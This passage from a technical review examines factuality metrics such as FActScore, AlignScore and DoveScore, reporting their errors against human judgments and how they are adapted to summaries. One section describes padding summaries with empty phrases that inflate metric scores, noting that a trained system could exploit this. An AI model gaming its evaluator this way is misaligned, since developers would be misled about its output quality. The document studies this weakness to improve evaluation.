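InstructGPT did the splitting in step 2, guided by eight worked examples. In one, "He was an American composer, conductor, and musical director" becomes four facts, one for his nationality and one for each job. Another splits the statement that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 into three facts, each repeating the previous one and adding a detail. The code that Min (2023) released removes exact duplicates, but not overlapping facts like these. It also usually drops a fact if it contains a date or number that wasn't in the sentence, which removes some of the details InstructGPT made up.

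In step 3, the software cuts each Wikipedia page into passages of up to 256 tokens and ranks them by how closely they match the fact. Three different ranking methods gave almost the same accuracy.

The prompt in step 4 names the subject of the biography, includes an instruction to answer from the passages, and ends with the fact and the question. If the software can read the judge's probabilities, it compares those for "True" and "False". Otherwise it searches the reply for the two words. If it finds neither, it accepts the fact unless the reply includes "not", "cannot", "unknown" or "information". Min's code runs ChatGPT at a temperature of 0.7, so replies to the same question can vary and a fresh run may give a slightly different score.

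Min and colleagues also tried a less direct judging method, in which a model turns the fact into a question, answers it from the passages and compares that answer with the expected one. This did worse because the questions were often vague. For a question about the job of Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect, the model's answer was "Vice President", which was also correct but didn't match the expected "Architect", so the method rejected a supported fact.

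The optional check in step 5 hides each token of the fact in turn and estimates its probability from the retrieved passages. It skips common function words and assigns a probability of zero to tokens that don't occur in the passages. If the average probability is above 0.3, the check accepts the fact.

The token method helps when the judge relies on a stereotype instead of the evidence. An instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. The token method rejected the claim, using a passage that described him as Canadian. Because a fact has to pass both tests, adding the token method can lower a text's score but never raise it.

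### How close the estimates came

Min and colleagues measured an estimator's error as the gap between its score for a system and the human score. The estimates below come from ChatGPT and from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA:

| Who judged the facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
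| ChatGPT with passages and token check | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA with passages and token check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Retrieval clearly matters. Without passages, ChatGPT accepted about 90% of the facts in its own biographies, when people had found support for 58%.

No single estimator achieved the paper's headline error rate of under 2% for all three systems. Reaching it requires using the best estimator for each system, which was LLaMA with the token check for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and either judge without the check for PerplexityAI. Someone rating a new system has no human score to guide this choice. Across all three systems, the largest error for ChatGPT with passages was 6.8 points, the lowest maximum of any estimator, while LLaMA with the token check was off by up to 9.9 points. Min and colleagues recommend running both of these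 estimators and reporting how well their scores correlate.

A small error in the total is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Random guessing would give every system a score of 50, which is only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT, but it couldn't rank the systems because they would all tie.

Min and colleagues measured judgments of single facts with F1, which combines the share of rejected facts that were unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that were rejected. ChatGPT with passages had the highest F1 for all three systems, at 87.5, 80.2 and 65.8, compared with 83.2, 70.5 and 53.3 for LLaMA with the token check. However, LLaMA's total score was closer to the human score for text from InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

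The balance of mistakes described earlier explains this:

estimated score − true score = (wrong acceptances − wrong rejections) / number of facts

Suppose the source supports 42 of 100 facts. A judge that wrongly accepts seven facts and wrongly rejects one makes eight mistakes and reports 48%. Another judge that wrongly accepts nine and wrongly rejects ten makes 19 mistakes but reports 41%, much closer to the true 42%. These numbers are invented, but the reported percentages are close to the two judges' estimates for InstructGPT.

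How much the mistakes cancelled out depended on the texts. On PerplexityAI's biographies, LLaMA alone gave almost exactly the right score, and adding the token check made it reject too many facts. Few mistakes can cancel out in a single short summary. If the summary contains six facts, one wrong verdict moves the score by about 17 points.

Most of ChatGPT's mistakes as a judge seem to have come from the evidence it was given. In 21 of 30 sampled mistakes, the retrieved passages contained nothing that directly supported or contradicted the fact. In another five, ChatGPT answered correctly when given only the relevant passage, but incorrectly when the other passages were included. Only one was a plain misjudgement made with the right passage available.

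### The penalty for short answers

The released software can return a lower score than the definition does. By default it penalizes texts with fewer than ten atomic facts, which Min and colleagues equate to about two sentences. In Min's code, the score of a text with n facts is multiplied by

exp(1 − γ/n) if n ≤ γ, and 1 otherwise

where γ is 10 unless the user changes it. For the bridge summary the factor is exp(1 − 10/6), or about 0.51, so its score falls from 0.83 to 0.43. A summary with four facts, all of them supported, would get only 0.22.

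The penalty makes sense for biographies, where a model could otherwise score well by writing one safe sentence. According to Min and colleagues, it seldom changes the ranking of systems unless some of them always give very short answers. But summaries are supposed to be short, and penalizing short ones doesn't measure whether the source supports them. For summaries, it is better to set γ to 0 or use the unpenalized score, which the software also returns as "init_score".

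### Scores from 2023 and an open version

Min and colleagues then applied the estimator to biographies of 500 other people written by 12 language models, along with human-written ones. Human checking would have cost about $26,000. The human biographies scored well above those from all the models, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones in the same family.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced all 12. They are still useful for showing how much the score depends on the estimator, especially because Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, later rescored ten of the models with a different one:

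| Model | ChatGPT as judge | LLaMA with token check | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

GPT-4's precision was about the same as ChatGPT's, but its biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's 37. With ChatGPT as the judge, GPT-4's biographies had roughly 44 supported facts each and ChatGPT's had 26, a difference the score alone does not show.

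Lage and Ostermann rebuilt the pipeline because the original depended on closed commercial models and because the first LLaMA weights had become hard to obtain. Their version can use any compatible model from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, for both splitting and judging. They tested Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo.

Gemma and Llama 3.1, used as judges, produced scores close to the human ones. Gemma's errors for the three original systems were 6.3, 1.7 and 4.2 points, a total of 12.2. The total was 12.7 for the original ChatGPT judge and 11.7 for LLaMA with the token check, so an open model could judge the facts about as well. Olmo accepted far too many facts and was off by 10.9 to 24.6 points.

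Lage and Ostermann tested how well each model split text into facts by comparing its facts with the human-corrected lists, using a measure of similarity in meaning. Gemma scored 0.867, Olmo 0.864 and Qwen 0.619. Qwen scored lower partly because it kept explaining its reasoning. They chose Gemma for judging and Olmo for splitting, because Olmo's training data is public as well as its weights.

The scores from this combination correlate at over 0.99 with both sets of original scores, and the order of the ten models is the same as with ChatGPT as judge. The order from LLaMA with the token check differs only in that ChatGPT is slightly above GPT-4. But the new scores are much lower, and Lage and Ostermann do not explain why.

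Gemma is probably not the cause, because it slightly overestimated the scores of InstructGPT and ChatGPT when it judged human-corrected facts. Olmo's splitting is a more likely cause. The similarity test matched each generated fact with its closest human counterpart, so it could have missed repeated or omitted facts. Whatever the cause, FActScores from different estimators aren't directly comparable, even when the estimators rank models almost identically.

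### Checking a summary against its own source

Min and colleagues came closest to testing summaries in a small trial with research papers on language processing. They asked ChatGPT to summarize ten papers from their titles alone and checked the answers against a collection of papers in the field. The automatic score was 73.6 and the human score was 66.2, an error similar to those for biographies. The trial still tested ChatGPT's recall, since it wasn't given the papers.

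When the summary's source is available, FActScore doesn't need to search a large collection for evidence. The original software already searches only one Wikipedia page per person, and it accepts other knowledge sources, so a user could register each source document as a separate page. Five passages of 256 tokens would cover a news article of up to 1,280 tokens, but only part of a longer document. A judge that can read long texts could instead receive the whole source. That should prevent many of the mistakes that came from missing evidence, particularly when the judge has to check that something is absent from the source, but it might cause more of the mistakes that came from distracting passages.

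Pronouns are harder to handle in summaries than in biographies. The splitter works on one sentence at a time and often produces facts such as "He is a producer". In a biography, this does little harm when the judge's prompt names the person, since "he" nearly always refers to that person. A summary often has no single subject. SAFE, a similar metric, rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, and an adapted FActScore may need to do the same.

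"Unsupported" also means something different for a summary than for a biography. A claim in a biography that Wikipedia doesn't support may well be false, while an unsupported claim in a summary may only be missing from the document. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* measured the effect by running FActScore and three related metrics twice, with GPT-5.4 doing the splitting and judging. The first run used the source document and web pages as evidence, and the second used the source alone.

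Human summaries scored higher than the average model summary in both runs on every dataset except SciNews, one of the five, which pairs research papers with summaries for the general public. With the source alone, the human summaries of SciNews papers averaged 0.689 over the four metrics, below all five models, which scored between 0.724 and 0.752. With web pages added, the human average rose to about its level on the other datasets. This fits the paper's explanation that human writers deliberately add background, which is common when explaining science to the public.

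The judge's prompt has to match the meaning the user wants. If the only question is whether a fact is true, the judge may rely on its training instead of the document. For summaries, the question should be whether the document supports the fact, and the prompt can allow more than two answers. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training language models with synthetic data, gives DeepSeek-V3 one Wikipedia article and has it label each fact as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The score is still the share of facts labeled supported, but the labels separate false claims from additions, which may be harmless. The paper also calculates its margins of error by resampling whole answers instead of single facts, because facts from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

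Anyone using FActScore also has to decide which inferences are acceptable. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* adapts FActScore to check assessments of emergency patients against their own records. It counts facts as unsupported if they don't match the record or a summary of the notes, but allows common clinical inferences, such as anaemia from a low haemoglobin reading. A stricter rule would mark down assessments that doctors would accept. Debatable support of this kind also caused most of the disagreements over biographies.

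Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, tested a system at a hospital in Taiwan that turns nurses' spoken reports into structured notes. They checked the notes with a metric similar to FActScore, from the RAGAS evaluation library. GPT-4o wrote the notes from a transcript, then split them into claims and checked each claim against a human transcript of the same recording.

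On 327 recordings, an average of 2.35% of a note's claims lacked support when GPT-4o worked from the human transcript. The figure was 2.51% with a speech recognizer trained on nurses' speech and 8.98% with one that lacked that training. The second recognizer made many errors, and a note that faithfully repeated them would fail the check against the human transcript, so the 8.98% figure doesn't mean that GPT-4o invented more.

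The averages also don't show how unevenly the errors were spread. With the trained recognizer, only 8% of notes contained any unsupported claim, so in those notes nearly a third of the content lacked support on average. For a nurse deciding which notes to reread, the 8% is more useful than the 2.51% average. Both figures depend on GPT-4o judging its own writing, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did no formal human check of the notes' accuracy.

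## Errors AlignScore misses and correct text it marks down

AlignScore sometimes misjudges whether a source chunk supports a summary sentence. Other mistakes happen because the alignment function never received the right evidence, or because high scores for other sentences kept the average high despite a bad one.

### Misspelt names and reformatted numbers

Wang and colleagues found clear misjudgements by making tiny changes to sentences that AlignScore had scored correctly:

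| Claim | AlignScore | LIM-RA |
|---|---|---|
| Archduchess Marie Louise was 18 when she married Napoleon | 0.9907 | 0.9542 |
| The same, with "Mari Louze" | 0.9650 | 0.4381 |
| The Blue Ridge Mountains are typically 2,000 ft high | 0.9812 | 0.9434 |
| The same, with "2000" | 0.0214 | 0.8621 |

Misspelling the archduchess's name barely lowered the AlignScore, but removing the comma from "2,000", which doesn't change the meaning, lowered it from nearly 1 to nearly 0. In a five-sentence summary whose other sentences each score 0.98, removing the comma would lower the summary's score from 0.98 to 0.79.

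The name example is more debatable, since most readers would take "Mari Louze" for a typing error. But two people's names can also differ by one letter, such as Smith and Smyth, and a checker that ignores the difference will miss an error that confuses two people.

To correct both faults, Wang and colleagues added about 40,000 synthetic examples to the training data for LIM-RA, their retrained version of AlignScore. Starting from claims that a source supports, they had a language model change one or two letters in the name of a person or organisation, and labelled the results unsupported. The model also rewrote numbers in some claims ("100" as "one hundred"), which kept their "supported" label, and changed the value in others ("100" to "101"), which lost it. LIM-RA therefore had to learn to check a number's value and ignore its format.

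On held-out examples made the same way, AlignScore's AUC-ROC (times 100) was 64.3 for names and 86.4 for numbers, while LIM-RA scored 84.8 and 91.8. A version trained on the cleaned data without the synthetic examples scored 64.0 and 88.0, so most of the gain came from the synthetic examples. AlignScore's original training data presumably contained few wrong statements that differed from the right one by a single letter.

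With a score of 86.4, AlignScore usually ranks a correct number above a wrong one, so the missing comma is probably an extreme case. The test also favours LIM-RA, which was trained on the same kinds of edit. On four general benchmarks, training on the synthetic examples raised the average only from 82.3 to 83.1, so near-miss names and numbers seem to account for a small part of AlignScore's errors there.

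### Surface cues

The comma example suggests that the alignment function may rely partly on matching characters and words. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for this kind of shortcut in six metrics. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from simple features, such as how many word pairs and names a summary shares with its source and how much shorter it is. They then used the network to sort other summaries by difficulty. They classed a summary as easy if the network's prediction was confident and right, hard if it was confident and wrong, and medium if it was among the least confident fifth.

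All six metrics did best on easy summaries and much worse on hard ones. AlignScore did fairly well on medium summaries but poorly on hard ones.

This is consistent with a reliance on surface cues but doesn't prove it. A summary that copies its source's wording and is still wrong probably contains a subtle error, which would be difficult for any checker to catch. Examples that people labelled wrongly would also tend to fall in the hard group, because their labels contradict what the surface features predict. Seo and colleagues judged at least 7% of the examples in their sample to be mislabelled, so these errors could affect the result.

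On ordinary claims, AlignScore's scores do seem to reflect degrees of support. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* found the scores well calibrated. It also reports that many claims received middling scores, and that the retrieved documents supported these claims only in part or by implication.

In a second, more direct test of the metrics, Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had labelled inconsistent and then corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in eight ways meant to preserve the facts, including paraphrasing, shortening and reordering sentences. A good metric's scores would rise after the corrections and barely change after the rewrites.

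AlignScore gave the corrected summaries higher scores, but it was also among the metrics whose scores changed too much after harmless changes to the text. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to score each summary directly, distinguished corrections from harmless changes more reliably. Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the rewrites, so a few may contain new errors that should lower their scores.

One of the eight edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source. For most of the metrics, this raised the score at least as much as a real correction did. This happens with AlignScore because it averages the scores of the summary's sentences. The faulty bridge summary in the earlier example scored 0.52. Adding a source sentence that scores 0.98 raises the average to (0.96 + 0.08 + 0.98) / 3 = 0.67, even though the summary still wrongly places Harlow Ltd in York.

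FActScore would rise too, because the source now supports a larger share of the summary. But the higher score would mislead anyone who wants to know whether the summary contains an error.

### Sentences with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores without adding facts. They listed word pairs that were unusually common in each metric's top-scoring summaries, such as "the document" and "document discusses". This gave them the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence that asserts consistency, which for AlignScore was "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

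On their own, these phrases scored on average over 0.2 higher than the real summaries with AlignScore and three of the other metrics. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors. The gains were often larger than the difference in score between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by small models such as Llama-7B. The phrases hardly changed the scores that GPT-4o-mini gave.

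In one case, chosen because the effect was large, AlignScore gave 0.33 to "The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013". The assertion added to it scored 0.93 alone, and the two together scored 0.76. Averaging explains only part of the rise, since the mean of 0.33 and 0.93 is 0.63. The padded version also added a full stop that the original claim lacked, and this may have changed the first sentence's score. The model may also have received the two sentences as a single text.

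The 0.93 score is itself wrong, because a document contains no information about its own summary and so can't support a statement about what the summary entails.

Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that such inputs may be "out of distribution", or unlike the text the metrics were built to handle, but reply that developers present these metrics as suitable for any document and any summary. The weakness probably matters little for summaries written without AlignScore in mind. It matters more when AlignScore is used to rank competing systems or to guide training, as in one of Ye and colleagues' methods, because a system could then score higher by padding its summaries.

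### Serious errors among correct sentences

Averaging can also hide an important mistake in a long text. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine metrics on 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. For each pair, a language model made one kind of change to the original report, and clinicians checked the result. Half of the changes could affect a patient's care, such as changing the size of a mass from 3 cm to 8 cm. The other half were harmless, such as changing a breathing tube's distance from a landmark from "within 1 cm" to "within 0.9 cm".

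On a scale of 0 to 100, AlignScore averaged 71.5 for the reports with serious errors and 63.1 for those with harmless changes. When the changes were to sizes and distances, it averaged 77.6 for serious errors and 25.8 for harmless changes. A hospital that used the score to pick out dangerous reports would often pick the wrong ones.

Li and colleagues blame AlignScore's lack of medical knowledge, but the test's design may explain much of the result. They kept most of the surrounding text in the reports with serious errors, so correct sentences could raise those reports' average scores. In the harmless pairs, they cut surrounding text, sometimes leaving only the changed part, so that metrics wouldn't give high scores just because the reports looked alike. A harmless change that stood alone had no other sentences to raise its score.

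Two other features of the test put AlignScore at a disadvantage. First, some of the serious errors were omissions, which it isn't designed to detect. In the four categories where Li and colleagues report them separately, omissions averaged about 93 and misstatements about 61. Second, "within 1 cm" doesn't strictly support "within 0.9 cm", so a low score for that change is correct under AlignScore's definition, though of little use to a radiologist. Even so, the serious errors averaged lower on AlignScore than on any of the other eight metrics. They averaged 97.3 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning.

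### Rewritten summaries of long documents

Mujahid and colleagues extended the rewriting test to long documents in 2025. They used human-written summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways that were meant to preserve its meaning, and six metrics scored every version. AlignScore's averages were:

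| Version of the summary | Court judgments | Stories | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Simplified | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Synonyms | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Shortened | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Paraphrased | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Rephrased with negations | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated source sentence added | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

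AlignScore fell most on summaries of court judgments, where paraphrasing alone lowered the average from 0.52 to 0.38. Editing these summaries changed AlignScore's results more than any other metric's. Scores for summaries of stories and papers changed less, but they were already very low. Although people wrote those summaries, most would fail a cut-off of 0.5 even before editing.

The fall in AlignScore's ratings after negation is weak evidence against the metric, because some of the negated summaries probably deserved lower scores. Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model to compare the edited summaries with the originals. The model marked 56% of the sentences in the negated legal summaries as contradictions, but only 0.4% of those in the paraphrased ones. They argue that a sentence can look contradictory alone while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. However, the negated summary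 they print as an example reverses some of the original's claims. The original describes neural networks that learn from observations of fluids, and the edited version denies that they do.

The paraphrased summaries are a better test, though no one checked them by hand against the judgments. AlignScore also has trouble with legal language on SummEdits, a benchmark of labeled summaries in which a language model inserts errors into correct ones. Wang and colleagues report that AlignScore's AUC-ROC was 61.6 for summaries of legislative bills, compared with an average of 80.6 over ten kinds of text. LIM-RA reached only 72.1 on the bills, so they are hard for newer checkers too.

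Mujahid and colleagues replaced AlignScore's own chunks with three-sentence snippets. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar sentences in the source, added the sentence before and after each one, and kept the score of the best snippet. Sentences in the judgments average about 28 tokens, so a snippet has about 84, while AlignScore's usual chunks are about four times as long.

The difference could have a large effect, since AlignScore's average for the unedited legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.52 to 0.64 as the snippets grew from one sentence to three to five. With its own chunks, AlignScore would probably have scored these summaries even higher. Some of the fall after paraphrasing may also come from the retrieval step, because a reworded sentence can retrieve a less useful snippet. The test therefore measures AlignScore as part of a retrieval system, and the standard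 version's scores may vary less.

### Evidence in different chunks

Summaries often combine facts from several parts of the source. *FENICE* (2024), which introduces a metric that checks extracted claims, gives the example "Regular exercise contributes to overall well-being". One source sentence links exercise to better mental health and the next links it to a lower risk of disease, so checking the claim properly requires both. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) shows that models that compare one sentence with another have difficulty when a summary sentence fuses several source sentences.

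AlignScore's chunks largely avoid this problem when the evidence is close together, since a 350-token chunk of a court judgment contains about 12 sentences. But two facts in different chunks never reach the alignment function together.

Suppose the 1,000-token article about the council meeting gives the bridge's price in chunk 1 and names the contractor only in chunk 3. The sentence "Harlow Ltd will build the £12 million bridge" is correct, but chunk 1 doesn't name the builder and chunk 3 doesn't give the price. If the alignment function scores the sentence 0.15 against chunk 1 and 0.20 against chunk 3 (invented numbers), the sentence gets the higher score, which is still only 0.20.

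This can happen more often in longer documents. In one collection of research papers used in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025), the average paper has about 4,400 words and would fill at least a dozen chunks. Zhong and Litman also point out that cutting a text at a fixed length can break up its sections and paragraphs, which separates a statement from the context that explains it.

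Mujahid and colleagues measured how similar each summary sentence was to the source as a whole. High similarity suggests a broad statement whose evidence is spread over many passages. For judgments and stories, AlignScore's results fell sharply as similarity rose. For the computer science papers, several metrics showed the opposite trend, perhaps because each summary covered several papers and the same claim appeared in more than one of them.

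Zhong and Litman address this by dividing the source according to its structure. A parser splits the text into short units, usually phrases or clauses, and arranges them in a tree that shows which parts are central and which only add to others. They then cut the source where the upper levels of the tree divide, so related passages are more likely to stay together.

They also adjust the sentence scores before combining them, because a plain average treats all sentences as equally important. In 3,138 summary sentences with human labels, errors were more common in those that the tree placed in a less central position. If s is a sentence's score, x is its centrality and x̄ is the average centrality in the summary, the first adjustment is

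adjusted score = s^(1 + x̄ − x)

A sentence with a score of 0.80 and a centrality 0.3 below average drops to 0.80^1.3, or about 0.75. A second adjustment lowers the scores of structurally complex sentences. Of the sentences with a wrong name or other entity, 79% contained more than one unit, compared with 69% of the sentences without errors. The difference is modest, but complex sentences are also the most likely to need evidence from more than one chunk. Zhong and Litman report improvements on several collections of long documents.

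### Sentences checked one at a time

AlignScore splits the summary as well as the source, which also loses information. Zha and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on ALIGN that if sentences are closely related, "splitting them discards document-level semantic information", which could worsen the results.

Pronouns are the simplest reason AlignScore may mark down correct text. If a summary's second sentence is "She resigned in May" and the source mentions three women, the alignment function may give the sentence a low score even if it is correct.

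AlignScore could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the council article covers both the £12 million bridge and a new library, and a summary reads "The council approved a new library. It will cost £12 million." Here "it" means the library, so the price is wrong. But a chunk with the bridge's price seems to support the second sentence on its own, so both sentences could score well. The unchanged average in *MiniCheck*'s rewriting test doesn't rule out such mistakes, since individual verdicts may have changed in both directions.

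Sentence order can also change what a summary implies. "The council hired Harlow Ltd. Harlow paid for the summer festival" describes a firm that gave money after winning a contract. If the sentences are reversed, the firm seems to have paid to win the contract. A source that describes both events supports each sentence in either order.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark from this kind of deception. They used GPT-4o-mini to split each of 1,303 correct summaries of books and television episodes into a series of events. They then shuffled the events and had the model write a fluent new summary that presented them as happening in the new order. In the easiest versions, 80% to 90% of all possible pairs of events were in the wrong order, compared with 5% to 15% in the hardest.

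AlignScore's average AUC-ROC was 56.6, not much better than guessing. It scored 56.5 on the easiest versions and 56.3 on the hardest, so the amount of shuffling made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini, given the whole source and summary, fell from 68.8 to 58.6 as the shuffling became subtler, which suggests it could follow the order to some extent.

AlignScore mostly gave low scores to both the correct summaries and the shuffled ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity from splitting the text into sentences. The sources average about 4,200 words, so having evidence spread across different chunks may also have contributed. FActScore, which divides the text further, mostly gave high scores to both kinds of summary and had an AUC-ROC of 50.5. A new metric by Zheng and colleagues, which also compares the order of events in the summary and the source, reached 65.3.

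## Errors FActScore misses and ways its score can mislead

FActScore's judge checks only the facts that the splitter lists, so it misses any error the splitter leaves out. The splitter can also list a fact that the text doesn't state, which can lower the text's score.

### One text, several lists of facts

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so the sentence makes two true claims and two false ones. Its score depends on how the splitter divides them:

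| List of facts | Score |
|---|---|
| He was a mathematician. | 1/1 = 100% |
| He was a mathematician. He was a philosopher. He was a food critic. He was French. | 2/4 = 50% |
| He was a French mathematician. He was a philosopher and food critic. | 0/2 = 0% |

The first list leaves out both errors, and the last combines each error with something true.

To see how much this matters, Wanner and colleagues took the 6,000 biographies that 12 language models had written for the FActScore study and split them into claims in six different ways. They used the same judge each time, LLaMA with the token check.

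They also proposed DecompScore, which measures splitting quality as the average number of facts per text that follow from the sentence they came from. A judge model checks each fact against that sentence instead of against Wikipedia. The six-fact list for the bridge summary would score 6. The false fact that Harlow Ltd is based in York would count because the summary claims it. An invented fact such as "Harlow Ltd has built bridges before" would add nothing to the score.

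| Splitting method | Facts per biography | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with new hand-split examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| Prompt asking for as many claims as possible | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| PredPatt, a program that uses grammar | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |

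The scores for the same biographies ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% across six methods of splitting text into facts, but PredPatt accounts for most of that range. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Only 86% of its facts followed from the sentences they were taken from. The other five methods were within 2.3 points of one another on average, though they differed by 5 points on GPT-4's biographies. GPT-4 ranked first with all five but third with PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

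The method with the highest DecompScore uses examples that Wanner and colleagues split by hand so that each fact states one property of a thing or one relation between two things. They took this idea from Bertrand Russell's theory of logical atomism. The examples seem to matter more than the instructions, since two prompts with the same examples but different wording gave nearly identical results.

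DecompScore is useful for spotting a splitter that invents or drops facts, but it also rises when a splitter produces more facts, whether or not the extra splits are useful. A splitter that listed every fact twice would double its score. Finer splits aren't always better, either. The human experts who corrected InstructGPT's lists for Min and colleagues merged facts nearly twice as often as they split them.

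Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any fact that doesn't follow from the sentence it came from before judging the rest. With FActScore's prompt, this raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%. ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2% to 59.9%, while InstructGPT's rose only from 43.6% to 44.0%.

Refusals probably explain the difference. Some of the biographies were replies in which a model said it had no information about the person, and the splitter turned these into facts too. ChatGPT declined about 16% of the prompts and InstructGPT almost none. Filtering out a refusal's facts removes the refusal from the average, as FActScore's original definition requires. So most of the gain isn't evidence that the splitter had been inventing facts about people.

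### Splitting medical answers

Biographies are easy to split because most of their sentences state facts about one person, but medical advice is full of conditions, instructions and remarks to the patient. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) tried FActScore's splitting prompt on 300 answers to patients' questions. A language model had written these answers by expanding doctors' replies on a Reddit forum.

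One answer suggested that the patient might need a specialist if certain tests were rare or uncommon. The splitter returned "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon" as two facts, although both were only conditions in the answer.

Two annotators checked the facts from three of the answers and found 14 of 75 valid (18.7%). Of the 75, 28% depended on missing context, and 28%, such as "I spoke to your doctor", could not be checked against a medical source. About a quarter repeated other facts, and nearly as many had lost a condition or qualification. Some facts had more than one fault. A new prompt with medical examples, also called MedScore, produced 28 valid facts out of 39.

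Three answers are too few to give precise rates. Huang and colleagues also wrote both the definition of a valid fact and the prompt that did well by it. But the choice of prompt clearly affected the scores for all 300 answers:

| What the judge checked the facts against | FActScore's prompt | MedScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32.0% | 70.5% |
| Passages from medical literature | 45.3% | 63.0% |
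| The doctor's original reply | 80.9% | 93.4% |
| The own knowledge of OpenBioLLM, a medical model | 84.3% | 95.1% |

Checking against the doctor's reply is the closest of these to checking a summary against its source. Some of the faults matter less there, because a doctor's reply can support "I spoke to your doctor", which a textbook can't. The two prompts' scores still differ by 12 points. A user would conclude that 19% of the content had no support in the reply with FActScore's prompt, compared with 7% with MedScore's.

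A stricter splitter can instead extract too few facts. VeriScore, a 2024 metric designed to extract only verifiable claims, produced ten facts from the same three answers, nine of them valid. But it extracted nothing from 44 of the 300 answers. Huang and colleagues left those answers out when they averaged the scores, so any errors in them did not affect the average.

### True statements in a misleading order

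Even when a summary is split into facts perfectly, FActScore can fail to detect that the overall account is false, because it checks each fact separately and averages the results. Changing the order of the facts doesn't change the average.

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which a man, Mike, hits his girlfriend Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes to the movies with John. A summary might instead say that Amy went to the movies with John, Mike hit her and they broke up. All three events happened, but the new order suggests that Mike hit Amy because she went out with John.

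Their benchmark of shuffled summaries, MontageLie, contains many such accounts. People checked a sample of 200 and found that at least 96% at each difficulty level changed the story's meaning, while at least 98% kept the events intact. Min and colleagues warned in 2023 that FActScore might not suit text containing "intentional or implicit deception".

None of the 17 existing evaluators that Zheng and colleagues tested had an average AUC-ROC above 65. They were three forms of ROUGE, two versions of SummaC, AlignScore, FActScore and ten language models that judged the whole text at once. These are some of the results, along with those for DoveScore, the new metric that Zheng and colleagues proposed:

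| Evaluator | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoveScore | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole text | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| SummaC, better version | 56.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| FActScore | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

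The paper describes the scores as consistently below 65, which is true of the averages, but GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 32B both exceeded 65 on the two easier levels. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. A better judge is less likely to improve FActScore's result, because a perfect judge would accept every fact in both versions.

DoveScore adds a check of the order of events. It separates a text's facts into events, such as "Mike hit Amy", and descriptions, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl", and checks all of them against the source. A language model then puts the supported events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the text. The order score is

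order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events)

The final score combines this with the share of events that are supported (E) and the share of descriptions that are supported (D):

DoveScore = α × E × order score + (1 − α) × D

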